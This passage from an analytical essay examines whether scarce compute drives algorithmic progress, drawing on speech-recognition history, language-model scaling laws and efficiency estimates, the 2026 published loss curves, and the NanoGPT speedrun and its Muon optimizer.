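A large part of the change came from more computing power. The Switchboard network had 45.1 million parameters, 18 times as many as the largest network of Robinson and colleagues, and was trained on more than twice as many hours of speech. At the usual 100 frames a second, one pass over the data took about 60 times as much computation. On the specialized hardware of the late 1990s, the same number of passes would have taken more than three years, compared with 21 days for the smaller network. Graphics processors removed this obstacle by making training 10 to 100 times faster.

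Compute alone was not enough, however. Switchboard results for networks of nearly the same size show how much the design mattered:

| Model, trained on 309 hours | Million parameters | Word error rate, second test |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 29.4 | 23.6% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 43.6 | 26.0% |
| The same, with five neighboring frames on each side | 45.1 | 22.4% |
| Network with seven hidden layers | 45.1 | 17.1% |

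The first of these networks performed worse than the Gaussian mixture, although it was 17 times the size of Robinson and colleagues' largest network. Adding layers without increasing the number of parameters lowered the error rate by more than five points. The comparison includes no deep network small enough for a 1990s laboratory to train, so it cannot show whether adding layers would have helped then.

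At least one conclusion reached when computing power was scarce did not hold once more was available. Robinson and colleagues had found that their networks worked best with few states, mostly one for each speech sound. Hinton and colleagues report that thousands of states were crucial, with separate states for the same sound depending on the sounds next to it. The connections to the 9,304 states in the Switchboard network took about 19 million parameters, over seven times as many as the whole earlier network had. Older systems with Gaussian mixtures already used such states, but the networks of the time were too small to benefit from them.

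Researchers first credited the breakthrough to *pretraining*, in which a network learns to model sounds one layer at a time, without labels, before it learns to recognize the states. Pretraining shortens the main training and keeps a network from memorizing a small dataset. On Switchboard, though, it lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) concludes that modern systems are quite similar to the older neural ones but have more computing power, more data and better training procedures. Pretraining is one of the few cases that support the technology reading, since it helped most when resources were scarce and helped less as they grew.

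### Was data the scarcer input?

Speech researchers may have lacked recordings as much as computing power. Labeling speech is expensive, and a large network trained on only a few hours of it will memorize the recordings. Results from Switchboard partly support this. The deep network did as well with 309 hours of speech as a more elaborate Gaussian mixture system did with 2,000, so the new algorithm saved at least as much data as extra computing power could have.

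But a lack of data does not explain the delay. Switchboard was already a standard test years before anyone trained deep networks on it. Robinson and colleagues had enough recordings to see that a larger network would do better, but they reached the limit of their hardware first. For much of the 1990s, data and compute were probably complements, so Acemoglu's model would predict more research on whichever was scarcer. Speech researchers worked on both, and the most successful methods used a lot of each.

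Scarce computing power did lead to savings in running the new networks. A deep network uses nearly all its parameters on every frame, and at first needed 1.6 seconds to process one second of speech. Storing the parameters as 8-bit numbers and using the fast arithmetic instructions of ordinary processors cut this to 0.21 seconds without loss of accuracy. A graphics processor took 0.066 seconds. Setting two thirds of the Switchboard network's parameters to zero even lowered its error rate slightly.

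Like beam search, these methods reduced the computation needed to use an existing model. The goal was obvious because a phone or computer must answer quickly, and researchers could check immediately whether a method worked. To discover that depth and thousands of states help, researchers had to train networks that were too large for the old machines.

### How acoustic models improve with scale

In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021), Droppo and Elibol measured how such gains depend on compute. At Amazon, they trained networks on up to 23,000 hours of voice commands to predict the next ten frames of sound from earlier ones. They compared transformers with an older design, the *LSTM*, which reads frames in order and updates a memory as it goes.

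For both designs, the lowest loss (prediction error) that a training budget C could reach followed the formula

L(C) = L∞ + (c/C)^α

Here L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, c is a constant, and α measures how fast the rest of the loss falls as compute increases. L∞ was 0.306 for both designs, which suggests that it depends on the recordings and not on the network.

| Design | α | Fall in removable loss when compute doubles | Compute needed to halve removable loss |
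|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.167 | 10.9% | 63.5-fold |
| Transformer | 0.197 | 12.7% | 33.7-fold |

Given the two values of α, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.197/0.167), or about C^1.18, to match a transformer trained with compute C. The transformer's compute-equivalent gain is therefore proportional to C^0.18, and a thousand times more compute makes it about 3.5 times as large. At small sizes the LSTM was better, so the gain starts below 1, as it does for multilevel Monte Carlo on small problems.

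Researchers have compared the same two designs on text. For speech, the transformer's lead at large scale is partly an extrapolation, because Droppo and Elibol expected it to come "as the model size grows". They measured the error in predicting sound and did not test whether reducing it leads to fewer wrongly transcribed words.

They also estimate that researchers should increase the data 1.77-fold for each doubling of a network's parameters, so that a lack of data doesn't limit the larger network. A field with a fixed set of recordings would therefore soon get little from extra compute, even with the better design.

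### Speech recognition in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, the largest training runs in the field used far more computation than Moore's law alone would have allowed. In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 0.25 billion to 18 billion parameters on up to 360,000 hours of speech in 150 languages. The largest had about 400 times as many parameters as the Switchboard network and was trained on about 1,200 times as much speech. Allowing for its coarser frames, one pass over the data took roughly 100,000 times as much computation. Moore's law would have given a factor of about 90 over the same period.

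All the models used the same design and settings, so differences in their error rates come from scale. On six English tests, the average word error rate fell from 12.1 to 6.3 percent as the models grew 36-fold, from 0.25 to 9 billion parameters. At that rate, halving the error rate takes about 45 times as many parameters. This figure is within the range Droppo and Elibol found for compute and loss, though the measures differ and the match may be a coincidence.

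Larger models did not always do better. On a standard test of clearly read English, the model with 9 billion parameters got 1.9 percent of words wrong and the one with 18 billion got 2.0 percent. Canary, a model trained on only four European languages, got 1.5 percent wrong. Adding more recordings of the same kind also soon stopped helping, whereas adding speech from a new source produced large improvements in several languages. Bigger models did help the languages with the least data, whose average error rate fell from 59 percent with 1 billion parameters to 45 percent with 9 billion.

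Smaller models lead the public rankings. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) compares more than 60 systems on 11 datasets. The most accurate for English combine a Conformer, which mixes transformer and convolutional layers to process sound, with a language model that writes the text. Simpler methods of producing the text are much faster but less accurate. Nvidia's Canary Qwen 2.5B had the lowest average error rate in 2025, at 5.63 percent, according to The Decoder's *Open ASR Leaderboard tests more than 60 speech recognition models*.

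The website GMagazine reports that a 2-billion-parameter model from Cohere reached an error rate of 5.42 percent in March 2026, that one from IBM reached 5.33 percent five weeks later, and that rates have since gone lower. As with GraphCast, some of the high accuracy these systems appear to get from little compute comes from earlier computation, in this case the training of the borrowed language models on text.

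Researchers now also use compute to make training data. *WorldSpeech* (2026), a project to collect speech in many languages, used about 19,400 hours of graphics processor time. Most of that time went to automatic transcription, which matched recordings to existing text. Where this works, compute can partly replace human labeling, which it was less able to do in the 1990s.

Beam search is still in use, and Chen and colleagues tested what it is worth when the computation for recognizing speech is limited. They gave smaller models wider beams so that all four used roughly the same amount:

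| Parameters | Paths kept | Trillion operations | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 billion | 10 | 48.7 | 8.33% |
| 2 billion | 4 | 36.2 | 4.69% |
| 4 billion | 2 | 42.3 | 4.52% |
| 9 billion | 1 | 47.7 | 4.52% |

The smallest model made almost twice as many errors as the largest, even though it kept ten paths in its beam and the largest kept only one. Above 4 billion parameters, the same amount of computation worked equally well whether it was used for a larger model or a wider beam.

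## Language models: efficiency gains that grow with training compute

In Droppo and Elibol's speech experiments, the transformer's lead over the LSTM grew slowly with training compute, roughly as C^0.18. The lead grows faster on text, and the compute used to train language models has risen so much that it may account for most of the algorithmic progress measured in these models.

Researchers usually measure that progress by *pretraining loss*, a model's average error in predicting unseen text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of that word's probability, so 50 percent gives a loss of 0.69 and 10 percent gives 2.3. The model's loss, also called its log-perplexity,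 is the average over a large collection of text.

Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of language models and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, for a total gain of 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues date that gain to 2012–2023 and compare it with growth in training compute of about seven orders of magnitude. By those figures, algorithms account for 38 percent of the progress, compared with 42 percent if the gain is set against the million-fold growth in compute since 2014. A 2014 start fits the eight-month pace better, because a 22,000-fold gain takes about nine and a half years at that pace, and eleven years would bring a 93,000-fold gain.

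The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other, similar estimates of the pace: a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and an estimate of threefold a year based on the prices of open models. Training budgets were growing several-fold a year over the period these estimates cover, so even estimates that agree can't show how much the same algorithms would have gained on a fixed budget.

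### Swapping the parts of a small transformer

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions that produced the 22,000-fold gain. They began with *ablations*, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it matters. They trained a small transformer with modern parts, swapped in older parts one at a time, and recorded how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

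The parts included the rule for how artificial neurons respond to inputs, the method of encoding word order, and the normalization that keeps values inside the network stable. The team also varied the optimizer, which adjusts the parameters during training, and the schedule for the size of those adjustments. The optimizer and the normalization mattered most, but each gave less than a twofold gain. The common schedules made almost no difference.

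Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, gives 21.7-fold, but the team measured a gain of only 7.9-fold when it made all the changes together. Several of the changes presumably solve the same problem, so each adds less when the others are already in place. The changes made since 2017 also overlapped heavily. Forethought reports that in the first version of the study, their expected combined gain was 3.5-fold and their actual combined gain was 1.3-fold.

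The team took estimates for three other improvements from published studies because they were hard to test cleanly. Better tokenizers were worth about 1.6-fold, better training data at most 3-fold, and mixture-of-experts designs about 2-fold. A mixture-of-experts network contains many subnetworks but uses only a few of them on each token, so it can have far more parameters without much more computation. Multiplying all the gains together gives about 76-fold at small scale, which is about 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

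### Why the transformer's lead grows

To look for the rest of the efficiency gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained the same designs at many sizes. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters and the LSTMs between 1.6 and 20.5 million, so even the largest was smaller than the Switchboard speech network of about 2011. The final experiments took three days on eight older-model graphics processors. The team scaled up both the modern transformer and a "retro" version with four of the post-2017 changes undone.

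The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a fairly high loss, about what a transformer reaches with 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss. The team extrapolates this advantage to about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, close to Ho and colleagues' figure of 60-fold for the same step.

The widening follows from the shape of the loss curves. As in Droppo and Elibol's experiments, part of the loss is irreducible, and the rest, R, falls as a power of the training compute C:

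R = a × C^(−α)

The last column of the table follows from the exponents.

| Design | a | α | Compute needed to halve R |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 31,000-fold |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 2,400-fold |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 1,700-fold |

The compute-equivalent gain of the retro transformer takes a few lines of algebra, with subscripts T for the transformer and L for the LSTM:

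1. A transformer with budget C reaches the loss a_T × C^(−α_T).
2. An LSTM with budget C′ reaches the loss a_L × C′^(−α_L).
3. Setting the two equal gives C′ = (a_L/a_T)^(1/α_L) × C^(α_T/α_L).
4. Dividing by C gives the gain, (a_L/a_T)^(1/α_L) × C^(α_T/α_L − 1).

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every budget. Here the power is 0.089/0.067 − 1, or about 0.33, so ten times more compute roughly doubles the gain. The next table applies the formula at several budgets, but its last rows could easily be off by half or more because the published exponents are rounded.

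| Transformer's training budget (FLOP) | Gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 |
| 10¹⁶ | 14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 62 |
| 10²⁰ | 280 |
| 1.3 × 10²² (typical of notable models in 2023) | 1,400 |

These figures assume that the transformer has the budget in the first column. If the LSTM has the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP instead, the same two curves give a gain of about 230 from switching to a transformer. Any single number for this gain is therefore incomplete without the budget and the design that has it.

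Most of the other changes did not have this property. The retro and modern transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, as did transformers trained with an older optimizer, although those runs were less stable. Taken literally, though, the exponents of 0.089 and 0.093 would mean that the post-2017 changes improved efficiency about 1.1-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 2-fold at 2023 budgets.

### The Chinchilla correction

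The second large gain that grows with scale came from dividing training compute differently, not from a new design. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data, so a team with more compute has to decide how to divide it between a larger network and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of the increase for a larger network. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow about equally, and named a model trained that way Chinchilla.

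Given 100 times as much compute, Kaplan's rule makes the network about 29 times as large and the dataset 3.5 times as large, while Hoffmann's rule makes the network about 8 times as large and the dataset about 12 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues used Hoffmann's published formula for the loss as a function of network size and data to calculate how much compute the older rule wastes. It wastes almost none at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but uses 3.7 times as much as necessary at 1.3 × 10²² and, by Gundlach's equation, roughly 18 times as much at 10²⁴. Kaplan and colleagues had little chance of noticing the waste because it is small within the range they tested.

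Later research traced part of the 2020 error to the small size of the models in the experiments. Researchers with little compute had measured a trend accurately enough for their own purposes, but it led to the wrong advice for large runs.

As Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge, it isn't clear that every developer followed the 2020 rule. The factor of 3.7 therefore describes an available gain, not necessarily one the field made.

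### Rebuilding the total

Multiplying the pieces at 2023 budgets gives an estimate of total progress since the LSTM:

| Change | Gain | Part of the logarithmic total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer scaled by the 2020 rule | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing between network and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes assumed to be scale-invariant | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

The scale-dependent part is therefore 88 percent. The factor of 2.6 includes the 2-fold gain assumed for mixture-of-experts designs, so everything in the ablations contributes a factor of only about 1.3. Multiplying 352 by 3.7 gives about 1,300, close to the 1,400 calculated directly from the power laws.

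The study's estimate of the total efficiency gain has changed between versions. The first version put it at 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, according to Forethought. Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930-fold for 2012 to 2023 in the abstract for a 2026 conference, and 3,360-fold for the same years in their latest revision. Scale-dependent gains supply close to 90 percent of the logarithmic total in both of these later versions, but the total itself is imprecise, since it halved between them.

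Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times the latest one. Better data, better tokenizers and many small inventions that nobody tested could explain the difference. Ho and colleagues' estimate may also be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 note by Whitfill, who argued that newer models tend to have both better algorithms and more compute, and that correcting for this could cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

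### Small budgets against large ones

Moore's law gives a 32-fold hardware gain over ten years. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress was smaller than this for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, at about 20-fold, but in the thousands for the largest runs. The next table shows the algorithmic share of progress in each case.

| Runs | Algorithmic gain | Growth in compute | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|
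| Largest, by Ho and colleagues' estimate | 22,000 | 10 million, all growth in training runs | 38% |
| Largest, by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate | 3,360 | 10 million, all growth in training runs | 34% |
| Largest, by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate | 3,360 | 32, cheaper hardware only | 70% |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 20 | 32, cheaper hardware only | 46% |

The 46 percent share for small runs and the 34 percent share for large ones don't show that algorithms matter more where compute is scarce, because the two percentages have different denominators. For a team that stays at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the only gain from compute is that runs get cheaper, while the largest developers also spent far more money. If we count only cheaper hardware in both cases, algorithms supply 70 percent of the progress in large runs and 46 percent in small ones.

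As in the arithmetic reading, algorithms have a fairly high share in small runs because K is small, even though A is about 170 times smaller than in the largest runs. For the designs that Gundlach and colleagues tested, efficiency gains grew with compute, which is the opposite of the technology reading.

Their comparison with hardware is fragile, though, because the 20-fold figure leaves out data and tokenizers. Their tally with those included is 76-fold even at 10¹⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the 32-fold gain from hardware and would raise algorithms' share of progress in small runs to about 56 percent. The ablations also leave out ideas that people would find only by deliberately looking for small-run gains, as contests with capped budgets encourage them to do.

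### Progress that depends on the reference

Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the reference algorithm. They imagine a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, changing only the amount of compute, which grows. The model's efficiency appears to rise by about 63 percent a year when measured against the LSTM, but it is always twice that of an ordinary transformer, so by that measure the rate of progress is zero.

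Growth in training compute accounts for the entire 63 percent, just as larger grids account for multigrid's growing advantage. Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and the transformer's advantage grows with roughly the cube root of compute. The cube root of 4.1 is 1.6, which gives growth of about 60 percent a year.

Measured rates of progress are therefore hard to apply to a field, or a future, in which compute budgets stop growing. Forethought used the first version of the study to compare progress under growing and constant compute. With the historical growth in compute, efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose only 155-fold over the same period, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of that gain came from the transformer, so the pace since its arrival would be much slower still. A different constant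 budget would give a different rate.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The scaling runs used budgets around 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate to about 100,000 times more compute than the team measured. Over that range, a small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the result. Gundlach and colleagues widened and narrowed the gap between the exponents by 25 percent. The total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when they held the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold when they did not. Scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total in both exercises. The assumed irreducible loss mattered much less.

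The LSTM might also have performed better with more tuning. The team tuned its learning rate at each size, just as it tuned the transformer's, removed the dropout that hurt it, and checked that two layers did worse than one. But researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well, and hardly anyone has made that effort for LSTMs on modern datasets. With optimizers, too, people long believed that the older method was much worse at training transformers, until somebody found settings that nearly closed the gap. If better settings gave the LSTM a larger exponent, much of the 352-fold gain would disappear.

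Mixture-of-experts designs, however, may add to the gains that grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues counted them as a constant 2-fold improvement, but Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰. Both studies found that the gain grows with compute, but they disagree about its size, since the larger gain comes at the smaller budget. If we use the 7-fold figure and count it as scale-dependent, the total rises to about 12,000-fold, and changes that work equally well at every scale account for only 3 percent of the logarithmic gain.

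### Better data may favor small runs

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data. They note that loss is hard to compare across datasets because it depends on the text as well as the model. They relied on published comparisons and credited data with at most a 3-fold efficiency gain, since most older collections of web text are within that range of one another.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, avoided the problem by scoring models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building a model and one public dataset, then trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training these combinations can show that a 2025 recipe on 2019 data does worse than a 2019 recipe on 2025 data, which comparing models released over time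 cannot.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data improved training efficiency 12-fold and better models improved it 3.7-fold. The two gains were nearly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years. Moore's law would have given 8-fold over the same period, so algorithms account for about 65 percent of progress if better data counts as an algorithm. This implies much faster algorithmic progress at modest compute budgets than the 20-fold estimate for ten years, and the six-year period starts two years after the transformer appeared.

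The benchmarks may explain some of the difference. Curators of recent datasets trained filters to keep text that improves a model's performance, which could raise scores on simple tests more than it improves prediction in general. Patel and Han also say their results are noisier than a comparison of loss would be.

They suspect that the data gains shrink as models grow. A small network can learn only a little, so it benefits from carefully chosen text. A large one can learn from mediocre text as well as good text, and strict filtering would force it to train on the same pages many times, which works worse than using a bigger, less selective collection. Forethought cites a paper claiming that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

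If they are right, better data fits the technology reading, because it helps people with small budgets most. Gundlach and colleagues' tally would also be biased, since it leaves out the improvements that favor small runs. Nobody has published a test of this at the budgets of the leading companies.

Patel and Han doubt that their 3.7-fold figure captures what model research achieved, because much of that research removed obstacles to scaling. Larger training runs tend to fail, for instance because memory runs out or parameter updates grow uncontrollably. A method that prevents such failures may save no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, yet a run a million times larger would fail without it. Compute-equivalent gains measured at small scale do not include this progress.

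### Measuring every few months

The distortion that scale dependence causes in an estimate also depends on the time between the old method and the new one. Davidson, who also led the 2023 paper on compute-equivalent gains, made this argument in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (November 2026).

AI systems that do AI research might be able to improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of hardware. In many models of this process, whether they can depends on how quickly algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort. Past efficiency gains might be a bad guide, because developers discovered an algorithm, scaled up their training runs, and then measured its effect at the larger size. Developers with fixed hardware would get only the smaller gain at the original size.

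Davidson agrees that this inflates the estimates but thinks the inflation is small, because companies probably compare their methods over short periods. An example with invented numbers shows the correction:

1. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP.
2. In 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, so the gain seems to be about 3.3-fold.
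3. The company then trains a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that one.
4. The gain at constant compute is therefore 2.5-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues' exponents can be used to estimate the size of this effect. If the old and new methods differed as much as the LSTM and the retro transformer did, a threefold increase in compute between measurements would inflate the gain by a factor of about 1.4, and the ten-million-fold growth in compute between 2012 and 2023 would inflate it about 200-fold. Successive methods within a single company probably differ much less than that, so annual comparisons should be fairly safe from this effect.

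The argument rests on a guess about how companies measure progress, and Davidson asks them to publish the figures that would settle it. It also does little to defend estimates that cover a decade, such as the 22,000-fold one. The correction concerns algorithms already found, whereas Gundlach and colleagues worry about algorithms that look useless in a small test and would help only in a large one. Researchers with a fixed budget might never identify these. Annual measurements made while budgets were growing can't show how many of the gains needed the larger experiments.

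### The loss curves of late 2026

Companies had almost always kept their pretraining losses secret, but on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published them for the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI had tested each model, before any later training, on the same unseen code from its own software. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use this measure to set shared safety standards.

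METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the 13 data points. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The Swedish technology site Techkoll reports that the ratio is between 4 and 10, depending on how the trend is fitted (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

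Such a break is surprising under a power law. If budgets and algorithms improve by a constant factor every year, the loss should fall by a little less each year. Either something made effective compute grow much faster in 2026, or something had held it back before.

We can roughly translate the size of the jump into effective compute. OpenAI's models of 2024 had a loss of about 0.90, but we don't know how much of that is irreducible, or the exponent for OpenAI's data. Suppose the irreducible part is between 0 and 0.5, and the exponent is between 0.093, which Gundlach and colleagues found for their modern transformer, and 0.154, which Hoffmann and colleagues found. A fall of 0.022 a year then corresponds to effective compute growing only 1.2-fold to 1.8-fold a year, and a fall of 0.156 corresponds to growth of between 3-fold and 200-fold.

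For comparison, Ho and colleagues' rate of algorithmic progress combined with the usual growth in training budgets comes to about 12-fold a year. By this very rough calculation, the slow years seem more unusual than the fast one.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, gw makes the same point, arguing that the pattern matches what was already public. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived near the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company could then fix its pretraining problems, apply the accumulated improvements, and scale up quickly with computing power that it had not been using for pretraining. gw isn't certain of this, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat.

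Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the early part of the graph similarly. Pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and the improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz attributes most of OpenAI's progress during that period to later stages of training.

The break could also be partly an artifact, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, since OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the figures correct for the change. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. The loss per token can then rise even if the model is just as good, which would hide progress before 2026 and make the later fall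 look more sudden.

Anthropic's figures favor the catch-up explanation over a general speed-up, though not decisively. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's loss curve on December 4. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies use different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

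Neither curve can be divided into algorithms and compute, because neither company published the training budget behind each point. Raschka would like to see the same chart with FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would let readers calculate the algorithmic share. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, far below outside estimates. If so, outsiders have been overestimating K, and algorithms account for more of Anthropic's progress than people had assumed. It would not mean that the company was short of compute, since its total spending was growing fourfold a year and experiments use compute too.

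### What the loss leaves out

After pretraining, developers use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Loss doesn't measure the resulting gains. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but Faisal reports that they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 and scored 137. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

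The opposite happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell sharply and broad capability indexes showed no matching break. Techkoll reports that METR suggested on December 5 that models also differ in how well they use longer answers. A model that thinks for longer can score better with the same pretraining, and such gains may have raised the indexes while the loss was flat. METR presented this as a hypothesis.

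The omission matters for the scarcity hypothesis because nobody knows how reinforcement learning gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, was equivalent to about ten times more pretraining compute, though each answer takes more compute. Forethought thinks these gains probably grow with scale, since a model must succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes, and small models seem to plateau earlier. But it has found no experiment that measures the gain at several levels of compute, as the scaling runs did for the transformer.

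## Language model research under tight compute limits

Most measurements of progress in language models come from developers whose budgets were growing. Some researchers have worked under a hard limit on compute, set by the rules of a contest or by US controls on chip exports. If scarcity leads people to develop better algorithms, the effect should be easiest to see in their work, because they use the same technology as the richest companies.

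### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Every entry runs on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 on unseen web text. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 4 percent. The contest started from the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with 124 million parameters. By METR's count, 36 people set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The next record, also from March, was 85.56 seconds, and at least 82 records had been set by July.

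The hardware never changes, so K is 1 and the formula gives algorithms a 100 percent share whatever the entrants do. The size and origin of the gains are more informative. METR sorted the records by where each idea came from:

| Origin of the idea | Example | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | A faster library for attention, the operation that relates tokens to each other | 6.7× |
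| Adapted from existing work with large changes | Skip connections borrowed from image networks | 3.0× |
| Invented in the contest | The Muon optimizer | 1.6× |

On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the progress came from imported ideas and only about a seventh from invented ones. The invented ideas produced gains of just under 30 percent a year, not far above the 22 percent a year for mixed integer programming. METR also sorted the records by depth and found that shallow and moderate changes, such as upgrading a software library or retuning a setting, produced about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup, leaving a factor of only about 1.5 for deeper ideas. One record was 30 percent faster simply because it used a newly released software function.

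The early entrants were mostly catching up with published research, so the contest's pace overstates how fast the underlying algorithms improved. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, while a third of the later records were inventions. METR cites two estimates that start from the original GPT-2, and in both, efficiency per FLOP grew 1.6-fold to 1.7-fold a year. This is faster than Moore's law, at about 1.4-fold, but much slower than the threefold a year that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models in general. Someone who trained a GPT-2 every year on a constant dollar budget would have got about 59 percent of the improvement from algorithms.

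Progress has not slowed much. In a July 2026 analysis, METR found that the average speedup per record had been steady since January 2025, and the work behind each record seemed steady too. It estimated that a 1 percent speedup takes about 16 hours of a skilled person's time, or $2,400. METR had expected the cost to rise, as it apparently did for the energy inventors Popp studied. The estimate is rough because it is based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's judgment of how long each change took.

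These results fit the incentive explanation, but they are a weak test of it. A contest with a fixed budget rewards only ideas that save time at that budget, so ideas that help only in larger runs would lose. Failed ideas don't appear in the records. Nobody knows, also, what the same people would have found with more compute.

The rules also limit the compute used in each run, but not the compute spent searching for ideas. At two dollars per chip-hour, a record run costs less than 40 cents. METR gave AI agents working on the contest continuous use of four of the eight-chip machines, and experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most attempts. Entrants could therefore run many experiments, and cheap experiments may explain the steady progress better than any motive to save compute.

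### From the contest to trillion-parameter models

The contest's best-known product is Muon, an optimizer used to set the third record. The usual optimizer, AdamW, calculates the adjustment to each parameter separately, whereas Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at once. A proposed change to a matrix is usually strong in a few directions and weak in the others. Muon makes the strengths nearly equal, so the network also learns from the weak directions.

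Doing this exactly would be slow, so Muon uses an approximation called Newton–Schulz iteration. It needs only matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. In the simplest version, each round replaces a strength s with 1.5s − 0.5s³. After one round, strengths of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.99 and 0.30. After five rounds, they are 1.00 and 0.94.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI then used Muon to train a model with 16 billion parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens. According to *MuonAll* (2025), this required adding weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters during training, and controlling the size of each parameter's updates more carefully. *Dion* (2025) discusses an estimate that Muon would add only about 0.5 percent to the computation in a run the size of Meta's Llama 3 405B, although the software of the time repeated some of the work and so added more than that.

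Chinese companies then used Muon to train larger models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek switched to Muon for faster and more stable training. The largest V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 13,000 times as many as the model the contest started with.

Research on small runs can produce methods that also work in larger ones. Muon's advantage may even grow with scale. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) trained networks of about 100 million parameters on up to 10 billion tokens, and the loss fell faster with additional data under Muon than under SGD, an older and simpler optimizer. AdamW would have been a more useful comparison because it is the optimizer Muon replaced in large models.

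Muon is still only one idea among 77 records, and people know about it because it transferred to larger scale. METR expects tricks that help only at small scale not to transfer. The known adopters are companies that publish their methods, while closed developers rarely disclose their optimizers.

### What DeepSeek attributes to its chips

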